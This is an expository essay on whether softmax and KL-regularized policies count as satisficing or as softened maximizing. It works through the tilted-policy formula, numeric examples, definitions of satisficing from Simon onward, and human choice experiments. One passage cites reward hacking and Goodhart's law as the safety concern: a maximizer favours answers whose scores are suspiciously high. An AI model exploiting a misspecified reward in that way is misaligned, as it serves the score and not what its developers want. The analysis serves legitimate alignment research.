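# Do Softmax and KL-Regularized Policies Satisfice or Softly Maximize?

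## Softmax and KL-regularized policies, and why their moderation is disputed

A softmax policy, or Boltzmann policy, chooses among options at random, giving higher probability to those that bring more reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A close relative, the KL-regularized policy, starts from an existing pattern of behaviour and shifts it toward reward. Developers use it to train language models.

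Softmax and KL-regularized policies are moderate in that they often pass over the best option even when nothing prevents them from taking it. Some researchers call this satisficing, the term Herbert Simon brought into economics in 1955 for settling on an option that is good enough. Others reply that neither policy's formula contains a threshold for "good enough", and that such a policy is a maximizer with added noise or a restraining penalty.

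### The objective and its solution

A policy π gives each action or answer x a probability π(x), and a reward r(x) scores x with a number. The reference policy π0 is the policy before any adjustment toward higher reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the language-model case, where the reference is a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The reward comes from a second model, which developers fit to human judgments about which of two answers is better.

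The other ingredient is a measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(x)·log[π(x)/π0(x)]

The divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If the reference policy gives some answer one time in twenty and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. If the new policy ever gives an answer that the reference never gives, the divergence is infinite.

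The KL-regularized objective is expected reward minus a charge for distance from the reference:

J(π) = E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π0)

Here E[r] is the average reward under π, and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics, where the same mathematics describes particles at a given temperature. Each nat of KL divergence lowers the objective by 1/β units of reward, so reward dominates when β is large. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) derive the same objective for an agent that maximizes expected reward while keeping its KL divergence under a fixed cap. β is then the multiplier that enforces the cap.

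Which policy maximizes J? Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the answer needs only one fact, that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Start by defining a candidate:

πβ(x) = π0(x)·exp(β·r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x)·exp(β·r(x))

Z is there to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives, for any policy π and any option x,

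log[π(x)/πβ(x)] = log[π(x)/π0(x)] − β·r(x) + log Z

Now average both sides over options drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ πβ), and the right side becomes KL(π ‖ π0) − β·E[r] + log Z. Dividing by β and rearranging,

J(π) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ πβ)

The first term is the same for every π, and the second is a loss that is zero only when π equals πβ. So πβ is the unique maximizer, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly its KL divergence from πβ, divided by β. We call πβ the tilted policy. When the reference policy π0 is uniform, it cancels out of the formula, leaving the softmax policy.

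Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes the textbook route with a Lagrange multiplier. It reaches the same place through an intermediate line that matters for the dispute. Call πβ(x)/π0(x) the weight ratio of an option: how many times more probable the option has become than it was under the reference. At the optimum,

log(weight ratio of x) = β·r(x) − log Z

This is linear in the reward, with slope β. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the weight ratio by exp(β), whether the option was terrible or already excellent.

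At β = 0, the exponential factor is 1 for every option, so the tilted policy is the reference. As β goes to infinity, the policy puts all its probability on the option with the highest reward among those the reference can produce. If several options tie, it divides the probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. An option with reference probability zero stays at zero however high its reward.

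Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a language model that maximizes reward alone collapses onto its single highest-scoring text. They add that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since a language model should produce varied text. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the KL penalty, which is that it keeps the model near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

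Dymetman traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and notes that people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) finds the objective still in use, both in training on human preferences and in training on rewards that a program can verify, such as the correctness of an answer. It also points out that practical algorithms optimize approximations to J. A trained model may therefore differ from the tilted policy that exact optimization would yield.

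### A warning about notation

Different fields write this formula with different letters, and they use β for two different quantities. In work on bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited time, information or computing power, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) write α for the inverse temperature in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, while Gottwald and Braun write β. Many papers on language models, including those by Rafailov and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, and Zhao and Dymetman, use β for the KL coefficient, which multiplies the divergence and is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature.

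The field also has no standard notation for the inverse temperature or the KL coefficient. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses β for the inverse temperature. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) uses α for the KL coefficient, the reverse of Ortega's α. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses η for the inverse temperature, which avoids the clash.

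From here on, β means the inverse temperature, so a larger β puts more weight on reward. A KL coefficient of 0.1 in a language-model paper corresponds to β = 10. This is the reverse of Rafailov's notation, in which raising β keeps the model close to its reference.

The size of β also can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards, because only the product β·r(x) enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies every option's weight by the same factor, which Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove the language-model version of this last result, in which the constant may differ from prompt to prompt.

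### Four answers

Suppose a system can give four answers to a question, A, B, C and D, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4. Its reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so better answers are rarer.

At β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies these probabilities by exp(0), exp(1), exp(2) and exp(4). The products are 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 2.730, which sum to Z = 5.154. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.097, 0.158, 0.215 and 0.530. The probability of the best answer rises from 0.05 to 0.530, and the mean reward rises from 0.80 to 2.71.

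The rule to compare it with is a threshold satisficer, which draws answers from the reference policy one at a time and takes the first whose reward reaches an aspiration level, the minimum reward that counts as good enough. With an aspiration level of 1, it rejects A and accepts B, C or D. It therefore chooses among these three in proportion to their reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a mean reward of 1.6.

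| Rule | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | D (reward 4) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (β = 0) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.5 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.230 | 0.209 | 1.57 |
| Tilted policy, β = 1 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.215 | 0.530 | 2.71 |
| Tilted policy, β = 2 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.932 | 3.84 |
| Threshold satisficer, aspiration level 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.60 |

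At β = 1, J is the expected reward minus the KL divergence from the reference. A policy that always answers D has a reward of 4 and a divergence of about 3.00, so its J is about 1.00. The threshold satisficer has an expected reward of 1.6 and a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, so its J is 0.91. The reference has zero divergence and a J of 0.80. The tilted policy has an expected reward of 2.71 and a divergence of 1.07, so its J is 1.64, the highest of any policy.

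Mean reward alone does not distinguish the two kinds of rule. The tilted policy at β = 0.5 and the threshold satisficer have almost the same mean (1.57 and 1.60), but the tilted policy gives the worst answer 28 percent of the time and the satisficer never does. The tilted policy also gives the best answer about twice as often.

### The argument that a tilted policy does not satisfice

The case against calling a tilted policy a satisficer has three steps.

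1. Satisficing needs an aspiration level.
2. A tilted policy has none, and it favours every gain in reward.
3. So the moderation of a tilted policy is not satisficing.

The distinction matters to people who worry about over-optimized AI systems because the reward is usually an imperfect stand-in for what anyone wants. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) warns that maximizing a badly specified objective can lead to reward hacking (scoring well in ways nobody intended) and to problems from Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes for it). A policy that settled for good enough would not favor an answer with a suspiciously high score over one that is merely fine, but a soft maximizer still would.

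The standard definition of satisficing supports the first premise. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the concept in economics, psychology and management, describes an agent who searches for an alternative that meets an aspiration level and does not optimize. Safety researchers use the word in much the same way. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that pursue goals without maximizing anything, defines satisficing in the glossary of *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* as selecting an option that meets a level of adequacy set in advance.

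The second premise holds most clearly for softmax. Pitis makes it an axiom of reasonable choice that a better action must receive a higher probability, and the softmax policy satisfies this axiom at every positive β. With an uneven reference, a better answer can be less likely. At β = 0.5 the best of the four answers is still the least likely, because its reference probability is so low. The weight ratio, however, always rises with reward. At β = 1 the ratios for A, B, C and D are 0.19, 0.53, 1.43 and 10.6, and a fifth answer with a reward of 5 or 50 would have a higher ratio still. The threshold satisficer's ratios are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so unlike the tilted policy it has a plateau, a range of rewards within which it no longer favours the higher one.

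Adding a constant to every reward also distinguishes the tilted policy from a satisficer. If all four rewards rise by 10, the tilted policy does not change, but a threshold satisficer that keeps its aspiration level at 1 now accepts whatever answer it draws first, and so behaves exactly like the reference. The tilted policy depends only on the differences between rewards, not on their absolute levels as the satisficer does, so its formula contains no fixed standard.

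Pitis shows that the return from a softmax policy never falls as β rises, and in the table the mean climbs from 0.80 toward 4. This is weaker evidence against satisficing than it may seem, because a threshold satisficer also earns more when its standard is raised. With an aspiration level of 2, it would choose C three times in four and D once in four, for a mean of 2.5. A rule is not a maximizer just because changing a parameter can increase its reward. A better test is how the rule responds to differences in reward when that parameter is fixed.

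The three-step argument is valid, so anyone who wants to call these policies satisficing has to reject a premise. Ortega and colleagues describe choices from a tilted policy as satisficing because a procedure for sampling them uses a target, which they call an aspiration level. If that target counts as a standard, the second premise is false, even though the target does not appear in the final probabilities.

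The conclusion is also only that a tilted policy does not satisfice, and a policy can fail to satisfice without being a maximizer in any worrying sense. Korbak and colleagues would rather drop the language of reward maximization altogether. They treat the reference as a prior belief, the factor exp(β·r(x)) as evidence, and the tilted policy as the updated belief under Bayes' rule. This is a fair description of the formula, but it changes none of the probabilities, and D is still 10.6 times as likely as it was. SatisfIA's working hypothesis is that an advanced AI agent must not maximize any function of the state of the world, but might be allowed to minimize a quantity such as free energy, which depends on the agent's own probabilities. J also depends on those probabilities, through its KL term, so even a project founded on distrust of maximizing might permit something close to a tilted policy.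 The claim that such a policy is a softened maximizer therefore needs a separate argument.

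## What a choice rule must do to count as satisficing

The idea that a satisficer needs an aspiration level comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which describes the procedure without naming it. As Artinger and colleagues point out, the word "satisficing" first appeared in Simon's 1956 follow-up. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since applied the word to rules that behave quite differently, so whether a tilted policy satisfices depends a good deal on which rule is meant.

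### Simon's house seller

Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows every option and can calculate which is best, with an agent of limited knowledge and computing power. One of his examples is a person selling a house who counts any price of $15,000 or more as good enough. If offers come one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before hearing the next, the rule is to take the first offer of at least $15,000.

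The aspiration level can change with experience, rising when good offers are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, so a seller who began by asking too much will eventually sell. An agent can also respond to failure by searching for options it had not considered, and Simon calls agents that rely on this response more persistent. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon's 1956 paper showed that an organism with very limited cognitive abilities could survive by using a well-adapted rule of this kind.

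Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of search. Simon estimated that a middle-game chess position allows about 10²⁴ legal variations over the next sixteen moves. When he searched two such positions only for a clearly won outcome, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Simon raises the objection that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, so the two prices should not count the same. He replies that the offers may not arrive together, in which case the seller never turns down one for the other. Or the extra money may matter so little to the seller that a two-valued scale, satisfactory or not, is a fair approximation. Neither reply implies that the seller would refuse the higher of two offers available at the same time. In the paper's appendix, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest.

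Aspiration levels also help when values have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how to trade one off against another. Henry Richardson, in *Satisficing: Not Good Enough*, considers this point correct but fairly banal, and distinguishes it from satisficing as a specific strategy that does not optimize. The point doesn't support calling a tilted policy satisficing, because the reward r(x) already puts everything on one scale.

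### Four definitions

Satisficing has at least four definitions. In the table, L is the aspiration level, w(x) is the weight ratio, and ε is a tolerance, a fixed amount of reward the agent is willing to give up. The last column applies each definition to a pure maximizer, which always gives answer D in the four-answer example.

| Definition | Exact rule | Does it need a level fixed independently of the best option? | Does "always answer D" qualify? |
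|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Draw options one at a time and choose the first with r(x) ≥ L, where L may change between draws | Yes, in the standard form | Only if L is above 2 |
| Plateau | w(x) = w(y) whenever r(x) and r(y) are both at least L, with lower ratios below L | No | Only if L is above 2 |
| Average requirement | E[r] ≥ L | Yes | Yes, for any L up to 4 |
| ε-optimality | r(x) ≥ max r − ε for every option the rule can choose | No | Yes, for any ε |

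The stopping rule produces a plateau when the aspiration level is fixed, but may not when the level moves. Suppose a satisficer holds out for a reward of 4 on its first draw, at least 2 on its second, and at least 1 from then on, much as Simon's seller lowers the price. It chooses B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, and their weight ratios are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which rise with reward at every step. The lack of a plateau in a policy's final probabilities therefore doesn't prove that no aspiration level helped produce them.

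A choice rule can also have a plateau without stopping its search early. A program could score all four answers, discard A, and pick among the others in proportion to their reference probabilities. Its choices would match those of the threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1, even though it had examined every answer. Quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of the reference policy, are another example.

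Requiring only that the average reward reach L is much weaker. With L at 1.5, the tilted policy at β = 0.5 meets this requirement because its mean reward is 1.57, even though it gives A or B more than half the time. A rule that answers A five times in eight and D otherwise also meets it, with a mean of exactly 1.5. Neither rule stops at an acceptable answer or has a plateau. Some designs for aspiration-based AI agents still use this sense of "satisficing", because an agent can plan for an average.

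For ε-optimality, take ε = 2. Since the best reward is 4, answers C and D qualify. A rule that gives D nine times in ten and C otherwise is ε-optimal while strongly favouring D, so it has no plateau across the acceptable answers. The threshold satisficer with a level of 1 has a plateau but isn't ε-optimal, because it may choose B, which falls 3 short of the best. (A theorem links tilted policies to this fourth sense.)

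If a fifth answer with a reward of 10 is added, the threshold satisficer still accepts B, C and D. The ε-optimal rule must reject all three, even D, which was previously the best answer, because its standard rises with the highest available reward. Like a tilted policy, the ε-optimal rule is unaffected by adding a constant to every reward. That invariance is therefore evidence that a tilted policy does not satisfice only if satisficing requires a fixed standard.

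Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, relax that requirement. They analyse an agent who stops at the first option above a threshold that depends on the menu, and they present this as a version of Simon's model. Even a level that is independent of the menu can lead an agent to optimize. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among gambles with unknown odds. It scores each gamble by n·(E − L), where n is the number of times it has tried the gamble, E is the average payoff so far and L is the level, and it picks the gamble with the highest score. They prove that the agent eventually settles on gambles above the level, if there are any. If the level lies halfway between the best and second-best gamble, only the best is good enough, so the agent ends up optimizing. A level of 3 would have the same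 effect among the four answers.

A pure maximizer satisfies both the average requirement and ε-optimality, so they are poor definitions of moderation. They set a minimum reward but don't limit the pursuit of more. The plateau is the property that matters for concerns about misspecified rewards.

### Two traditions and the cost of search

Artinger and colleagues divide the research since Simon into two traditions, according to what the agent can know. In the first, the agent faces risk, so it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Researchers judge satisficing against the optimum, and it either falls short or is the optimal way to search. In the second, the agent faces uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance, or a problem too large to solve, such as chess. Researchers cannot compute an optimum, so they compare rules by how well they perform, and simple satisficing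 rules often do at least as well as complicated ones.

The used-car market shows how the traditions differ. According to Artinger and colleagues, an equilibrium model from the first tradition fits the average and spread of prices for cars sold online, but it doesn't predict how dealers change a price over time. Nearly all dealers start high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sells, much like Simon's seller. Two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer.

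The survey also records a looser usage, in which any method that doesn't optimize counts as satisficing. Artinger and colleagues could not find this usage in Simon's early writings. It became common after "satisficing" had come to stand for his whole critique of rational choice theory.

Economists in the first tradition can argue that satisficing is optimization with a penalty for search. In the four-answer example, suppose each draw from the reference policy subtracts c from the reward. Half of all draws give B, C or D, so waiting for one of them takes two draws on average and yields 1.6 − 2c. Waiting for C or D takes five draws and yields 2.5 − 5c, and waiting for D takes twenty and yields 4 − 20c. Accepting any answer takes one draw and yields 0.8 − c. When c is between 0.3 and 0.8, the best policy is to accept B, C or D, as the threshold satisficer with a level of 1 does. When c is below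 0.1, the best policy is to wait for D.

Simon himself derived a result of this kind in his appendix, where a seller's best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally. But he notes that calculating this price takes almost complete knowledge of future offers, far more than the seller needs to use the price once it is set. A seller without that knowledge will start with a high acceptance price and adjust it after watching the offers, which Simon calls "a more bumbling kind of rationality". His main argument is that a theory that relies on search costs doesn't describe real agents, who generally don't know those costs.

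*We Are Optimizers* replies that Simon's followers attack too narrow a picture of optimizing. It argues that satisficing can serve an agent's overall aims and that an ultimately optimal decision need not be perfect. That is true, but the claim that people optimize becomes empty if every sensible shortcut counts as optimization, because then no behaviour could show that someone was not optimizing. The claim has content when it predicts how the aspiration level should change with the resources search requires and the prospects of search, and experimenters can check that prediction.

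### Taking less when more is free

Philosophers have asked a harder question about cases where no search is needed. If a seller has offers of both $16,000 and $25,000 and would prefer the larger sum, can it be rational to take the smaller because it is enough?

Michael Slote's *Two Views of Satisficing* distinguishes an instrumental conception, which he attributes to many economists and philosophers, from the view that settling for less can sometimes be rational in its own right. On the instrumental conception, settling for less makes sense only as part of a larger effort to do as well as possible. *Satisficing consequentialism*, the 1984 exchange between Pettit and Slote, contains the strict thesis that there can be good, if inconclusive, reasons to adopt a policy of satisficing, but that without such a reason the policy is irrational for anyone. Michael Byron's *Satisficing and optimality*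 (1998) starts from the view that practical reason consists in finding means to ends, and asks what relation the means must have to the end. If a means only has to achieve the end, the seller who takes $16,000 has done enough, but if it has to achieve the end as well as possible, the seller has made a mistake.

According to Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, David Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from optimizing by the agent's reason for stopping. Someone who stops looking because time is short may still be optimizing, while a satisficer stops because the option in hand is good enough. A table of probabilities doesn't show this reason, but one can test for it by changing how much time or effort each draw takes. If draws take none, an agent who accepted B only to save effort will now wait for D, while Schmidtz's satisficer will still take B.

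Search costs can't explain a tilted policy's moderation either. Its formula assumes every reward is already known, yet at β = 1 the policy still gives an answer other than D 47 percent of the time. In this respect it resembles the philosophers' seller more than Simon's. But it doesn't treat the lesser answers as sufficient. If the reward of D rises from 4 to 6, the policy's probability of giving C falls from 0.215 to 0.049, although C is as good as before, while the threshold satisficer still chooses C three times in ten.

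Slote's instrumental conception fits a tilted policy better, because the policy accepts less reward than it could get in order to maximize J. Anyone who holds that satisficing is always a means to some larger optimum can consistently call this satisficing. Used this way, the term doesn't imply a plateau or a level of reward that is enough.

### Detecting satisficing in people

People's final choices are a poor guide to whether they satisficed. Mark Dean's lecture slides at Columbia University explain why. If a satisficer always searches in the same order, their choices look like a maximizer's, because they pick the earliest acceptable option as if they ranked it highest. If the search order can change freely from one choice to the next, satisficing can explain any choices.

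Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove the second point for choice probabilities in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*. They treat every option as acceptable and set the probability of looking at an option first equal to the observed probability of choosing it. The tilted policy at β = 1 would then be a satisficer who finds all four answers acceptable and looks at D first 53 percent of the time.

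This is a weak reason to call the rule satisficing, since the preference for reward has only moved into the order of search. But it shows that a plateau is weak evidence of satisficing unless the reference policy is known independently. Developers usually know the reference policy for a language model, because they have the model from before reinforcement learning and can compare it with the model after.

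To make the model testable, Aguiar and colleagues assume that every option has some chance of coming first and that the agent is never indifferent between two options. If nothing on the menu reaches the level, the agent takes the best available. Two conditions then characterize satisficing exactly. Choice may be random only among options that the agent sometimes chooses from every menu containing them, and the revealed preferences must not be circular. Suppose someone always picks a when it is available but picks b half the time when the menu is b and c. The random choice shows that b is acceptable, so a satisficer would sometimes pick b over a as well. This person never does, and so is not satisficing.

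A softmax policy trivially meets both conditions, because it gives every option a positive probability on every menu. Choice frequencies alone therefore can't settle the dispute, even with this stronger test.

Experimenters have turned to evidence about the search itself. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, predicts that people should choose the last thing they looked at unless they have looked at everything, and that they should be more likely to stop when the best option so far is better. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found a stopping rule that mixed features of optimal search and satisficing. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, asked some of their 298 participants to name the chance of winning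 €14 instead of €4 that they aspired to in a good outcome and in a bad one. These participants received exactly the chance they had named if their investment met or exceeded it, and lost that chance altogether if it fell short.

The most detailed test is in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011). Each option was a sum of money, written in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions. Students chose from sets of 10, 20 or 40 options. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time and fell short of its value by an average of $3.12.

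A second version recorded how choices developed. Participants could change their selection at any time over two minutes, and the experimenters paid out whatever was selected at a random moment. Participants learned which moment only afterwards, so they had reason to keep the best option found so far selected. The 76 students faced 1,066 sets. For 68 of the students, Caplin and colleagues found that changes of selection went from lower to higher values much more consistently than random switching would produce, as one would expect of people who examine options one by one.

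The researchers estimated the value at which these 68 students stopped searching. The table gives these estimates, how often the students missed the best option, and how often a rival model, in which people examine all the options but misjudge them, predicted they would miss it.

| Options and operations | Estimated aspiration level | Missed the best option | Rival model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
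| 10 options, 3 operations | $9.54 | 11% | 8% |
| 20 options, 3 operations | $11.18 | 26% | 20% |
| 40 options, 3 operations | $15.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 options, 7 operations | $6.36 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 options, 7 operations | $9.95 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 options, 7 operations | $10.84 | 81% | 44% |

A fixed threshold correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and 78 percent with the harder ones, against 50 percent for guessing. The fit is good, though some individuals followed the rule badly. Caplin and colleagues let the threshold vary from decision to decision with a standard deviation of one dollar, so the chance of stopping rises smoothly with value. It still levels off, reaching 98 percent at two dollars above the average threshold, whereas the weight ratio of a tilted policy has no upper limit as value rises.

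The levels only partly fit the view that satisficing is optimization under search costs. Caplin and colleagues showed that the optimal rule for their task is to stop once the expected gain from examining another option no longer justifies the effort. If harder sums take more effort, the level should be lower for them, and it was. But the optimal level doesn't depend on the number of options, whereas the observed level rose as the number increased. In the two-minute version, the optimal level also falls over time, because later changes are less likely to affect the payment, but the researchers found no evidence of such a fall. They suggest that people were following a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

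The rival model adds an independent random error to the value of every option and assumes the person chooses whichever then looks best. Caplin and colleagues drew the errors from an extreme-value distribution, which makes the choice probabilities those of a softmax policy. Even with the size of the errors fitted separately to each kind of set, the model underestimated how often participants made mistakes and how much they lost. With 40 of the harder sums, it predicted an average loss of $2.48, but participants lost $8.30. It also predicted that people would switch to worse options more often than they did. A stopping rule therefore explains behaviour better than softmax for people who have to work to discover what each option is worth. The experiment does not settle how to describe a system whose choices follow the softmax formula by construction.

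## The case that a tilted policy is a softened maximizer

When a system is built to follow the softmax formula, we can tell from the formula how each probability responds to reward, without inferring it from the system's choices. We still need to define "softened maximizer", because the label could otherwise apply to any rule that sometimes misses the best option. A useful definition requires the rule, with its parameters fixed, to give an option more probability whenever that option's reward rises. Changing a single parameter must also be able to bring the rule arbitrarily close to always choosing the best option.

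The threshold satisficer has only the second property. An aspiration level above 2 makes it answer D every time, but at a fixed level of 1 it gives D the same probability whether D's reward is 4 or 400. A tilted policy has both properties. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KL-regularized training similarly, saying that the goal of maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

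### How the odds respond to reward

The weight ratio of an option is exp(β·r(x))/Z. Dividing one option's probability by another's removes Z:

π(x)/π(y) = [π0(x)/π0(y)]·exp(β·[r(x) − r(y)])

So the odds between two options depend on their reference odds and on the gap between their rewards. Pitis shows that with three or more options, softmax is the only formula that always favours the better option and makes the odds depend on this gap alone.

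The growth can be very steep. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider a KL coefficient of 0.001 (β = 1000), which they describe as commonly used. At this value, if two answers have the same reference probability and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the tilted policy makes that answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

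The formula also shows what happens at a fixed β when one option improves and the others stay the same. The rate at which its probability rises with its own reward is

β·π(x)·(1 − π(x))

which is positive for every option that has some chance of being chosen and some chance of being passed over. At β = 1, raising D's reward from 4 to 4.1 raises its probability from 0.530 to 0.555.

The weight ratio levels off only near its ceiling of 1/π0(x), which exists because a probability can't exceed 1. For D, the ceiling is 20. As D's reward grows, its ratio approaches 20, and D takes almost all the probability from B and C. A satisficer's plateau would leave the probabilities of B and C unchanged.

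### How expected reward depends on β

An exact identity governs the effect of β on expected reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves it by differentiating log Z twice. Since Z = Σ π0(x)·exp(β·r(x)), the first derivative of log Z with respect to β is

Σ π0(x)·r(x)·exp(β·r(x)) / Z = E[r]

which is the mean reward under the tilted policy. Differentiating again gives E[r²] − E[r]², the variance of the reward. Therefore

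dE[r]/dβ = Var(r)

Variance is never negative, so raising β never lowers expected reward. Expected reward stays the same only if every option the reference can produce has the same reward. The same proof shows that the KL divergence from the reference grows at the rate β·Var(r).

| β | Mean reward | Variance of reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
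| 1 | 2.71 | 2.17 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 3.84 | 0.36 | 2.61 |

The mean reward rises fastest near β = 1, where the policy still spreads its choices over answers of very different quality, and slows once D has most of the probability. Dividing the divergence's rate of increase by the mean's shows that, near any given β, one more unit of reward requires β more nats of divergence. Each further gain in reward therefore requires more divergence than the last, but the KL term never rules out a higher reward, however high the mean already is.

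*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching formula for a single answer. As β rises, the answer's probability changes at the rate π(x)·(r(x) − E[r]), so it gains probability only while its reward exceeds the current mean. The probability of answer C, which has a reward of 2, rises from 0.15 at β = 0 to 0.24 at β = log 2 (about 0.693), where the mean is exactly 2, and falls after that. D is the only answer whose probability rises at every β.

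This moving mean is a weak reason to call the policy satisficing. It resembles an aspiration level in that Simon's levels also rise when good options are easy to find. But Simon's seller uses the level to decide which offers to accept, and a tilted policy doesn't use its mean to accept or refuse answers. The mean only marks which answers would gain probability if someone raised β, and it approaches the best available reward as β increases.

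The variance identity is relevant to the second half of the definition, that changing β can take the policy all the way to maximization. The first half is about how the policy behaves at a fixed β, and the clearest way to test it is to add an option with an unusually high reward.

### A fifth answer

We can add a fifth answer, E, with a reference probability of 0.01, and scale the other four probabilities by 0.99 so the total stays 1. The table gives E's probability at β = 1 for several possible rewards for E, next to its probability under the threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1.

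| Reward of E | Tilted policy, β = 1 | Threshold satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 85.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 99.7% | 2.0% |

When E's reward is 10, it contributes 0.01·exp(10), or about 220.3, to Z, while the other four answers together contribute only 5.1. The tilted policy therefore chooses E about 98% of the time. The satisficer accepts B, C, D and E, whose reference probabilities sum to 0.505, so it chooses E with probability 0.01/0.505, or about 2%, for any E reward of at least 1.

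E takes most of this probability from D, which falls from 53 percent to 1.2 percent. D's weight ratio is now 0.24, so an answer the policy had strongly favoured is now less likely than under the reference. Under the satisficer, D falls from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

Lowering β to about 0.076 would bring E down to the satisficer's 2 percent, but the policy would then give A, the worst answer, 46 percent of the time. A tilted policy can't ignore the difference between a good answer and an extraordinary one while still responding to the difference between a bad answer and a good one, because the same β applies to both.

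The exponential makes the example more extreme than it needs to be. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* also studies a training method that leads to choices in proportion to reward. Such a rule would choose E 10/17 of the time, or 59 percent. It also favours higher rewards without limit, but far less steeply. E gains probability under both rules because neither has a plateau, but it gains nearly all of it in the example because of the exponential.

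The reference also offers some protection. If E's reference probability were one in a million, the tilted policy at β = 1 would choose E only 0.4 percent of the time at a reward of 10, but 63 percent of the time at a reward of 16. A low reference probability raises the reward an option needs to dominate, but any option with a probability above zero will dominate if its reward is high enough.

This doesn't make the tilted policy worse than the satisficer. If E is as good as its reward indicates, a rule that picks it 2 percent of the time passes up a great option the other 98 percent. The example shows how the two rules respond to a very high reward, not whether that reward is correct.

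### Weight ratio and probability

With an uneven reference, probability and weight ratio can put options in nearly opposite orders. At β = 0.513, the original four answers have these values:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | D (reward 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.276 | 0.277 | 0.231 | 0.215 |
| Weight ratio | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 4.30 |

GX-Chen and colleagues give the condition under which two options tie. With β as the inverse temperature, it is

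β = log[π0(x)/π0(y)] / [r(y) − r(x)]

where y has the higher reward and x the higher reference probability. Applied to the four answers, this gives a tie between C and D at β = 0.549, between A and D at 0.576, and between B and D at 0.597. D therefore goes from last place to first over a very small range of β. The probabilities follow the order of the rewards completely only above 0.693, where C overtakes B.

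GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation with two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted that the second would overtake the first at a KL coefficient of about 0.132 (β of about 7.6), and in the simulation it did so between 0.15 and 0.10. They conclude that the coefficient determines whether the policy favors likely answers with lower rewards or unlikely answers with higher ones.

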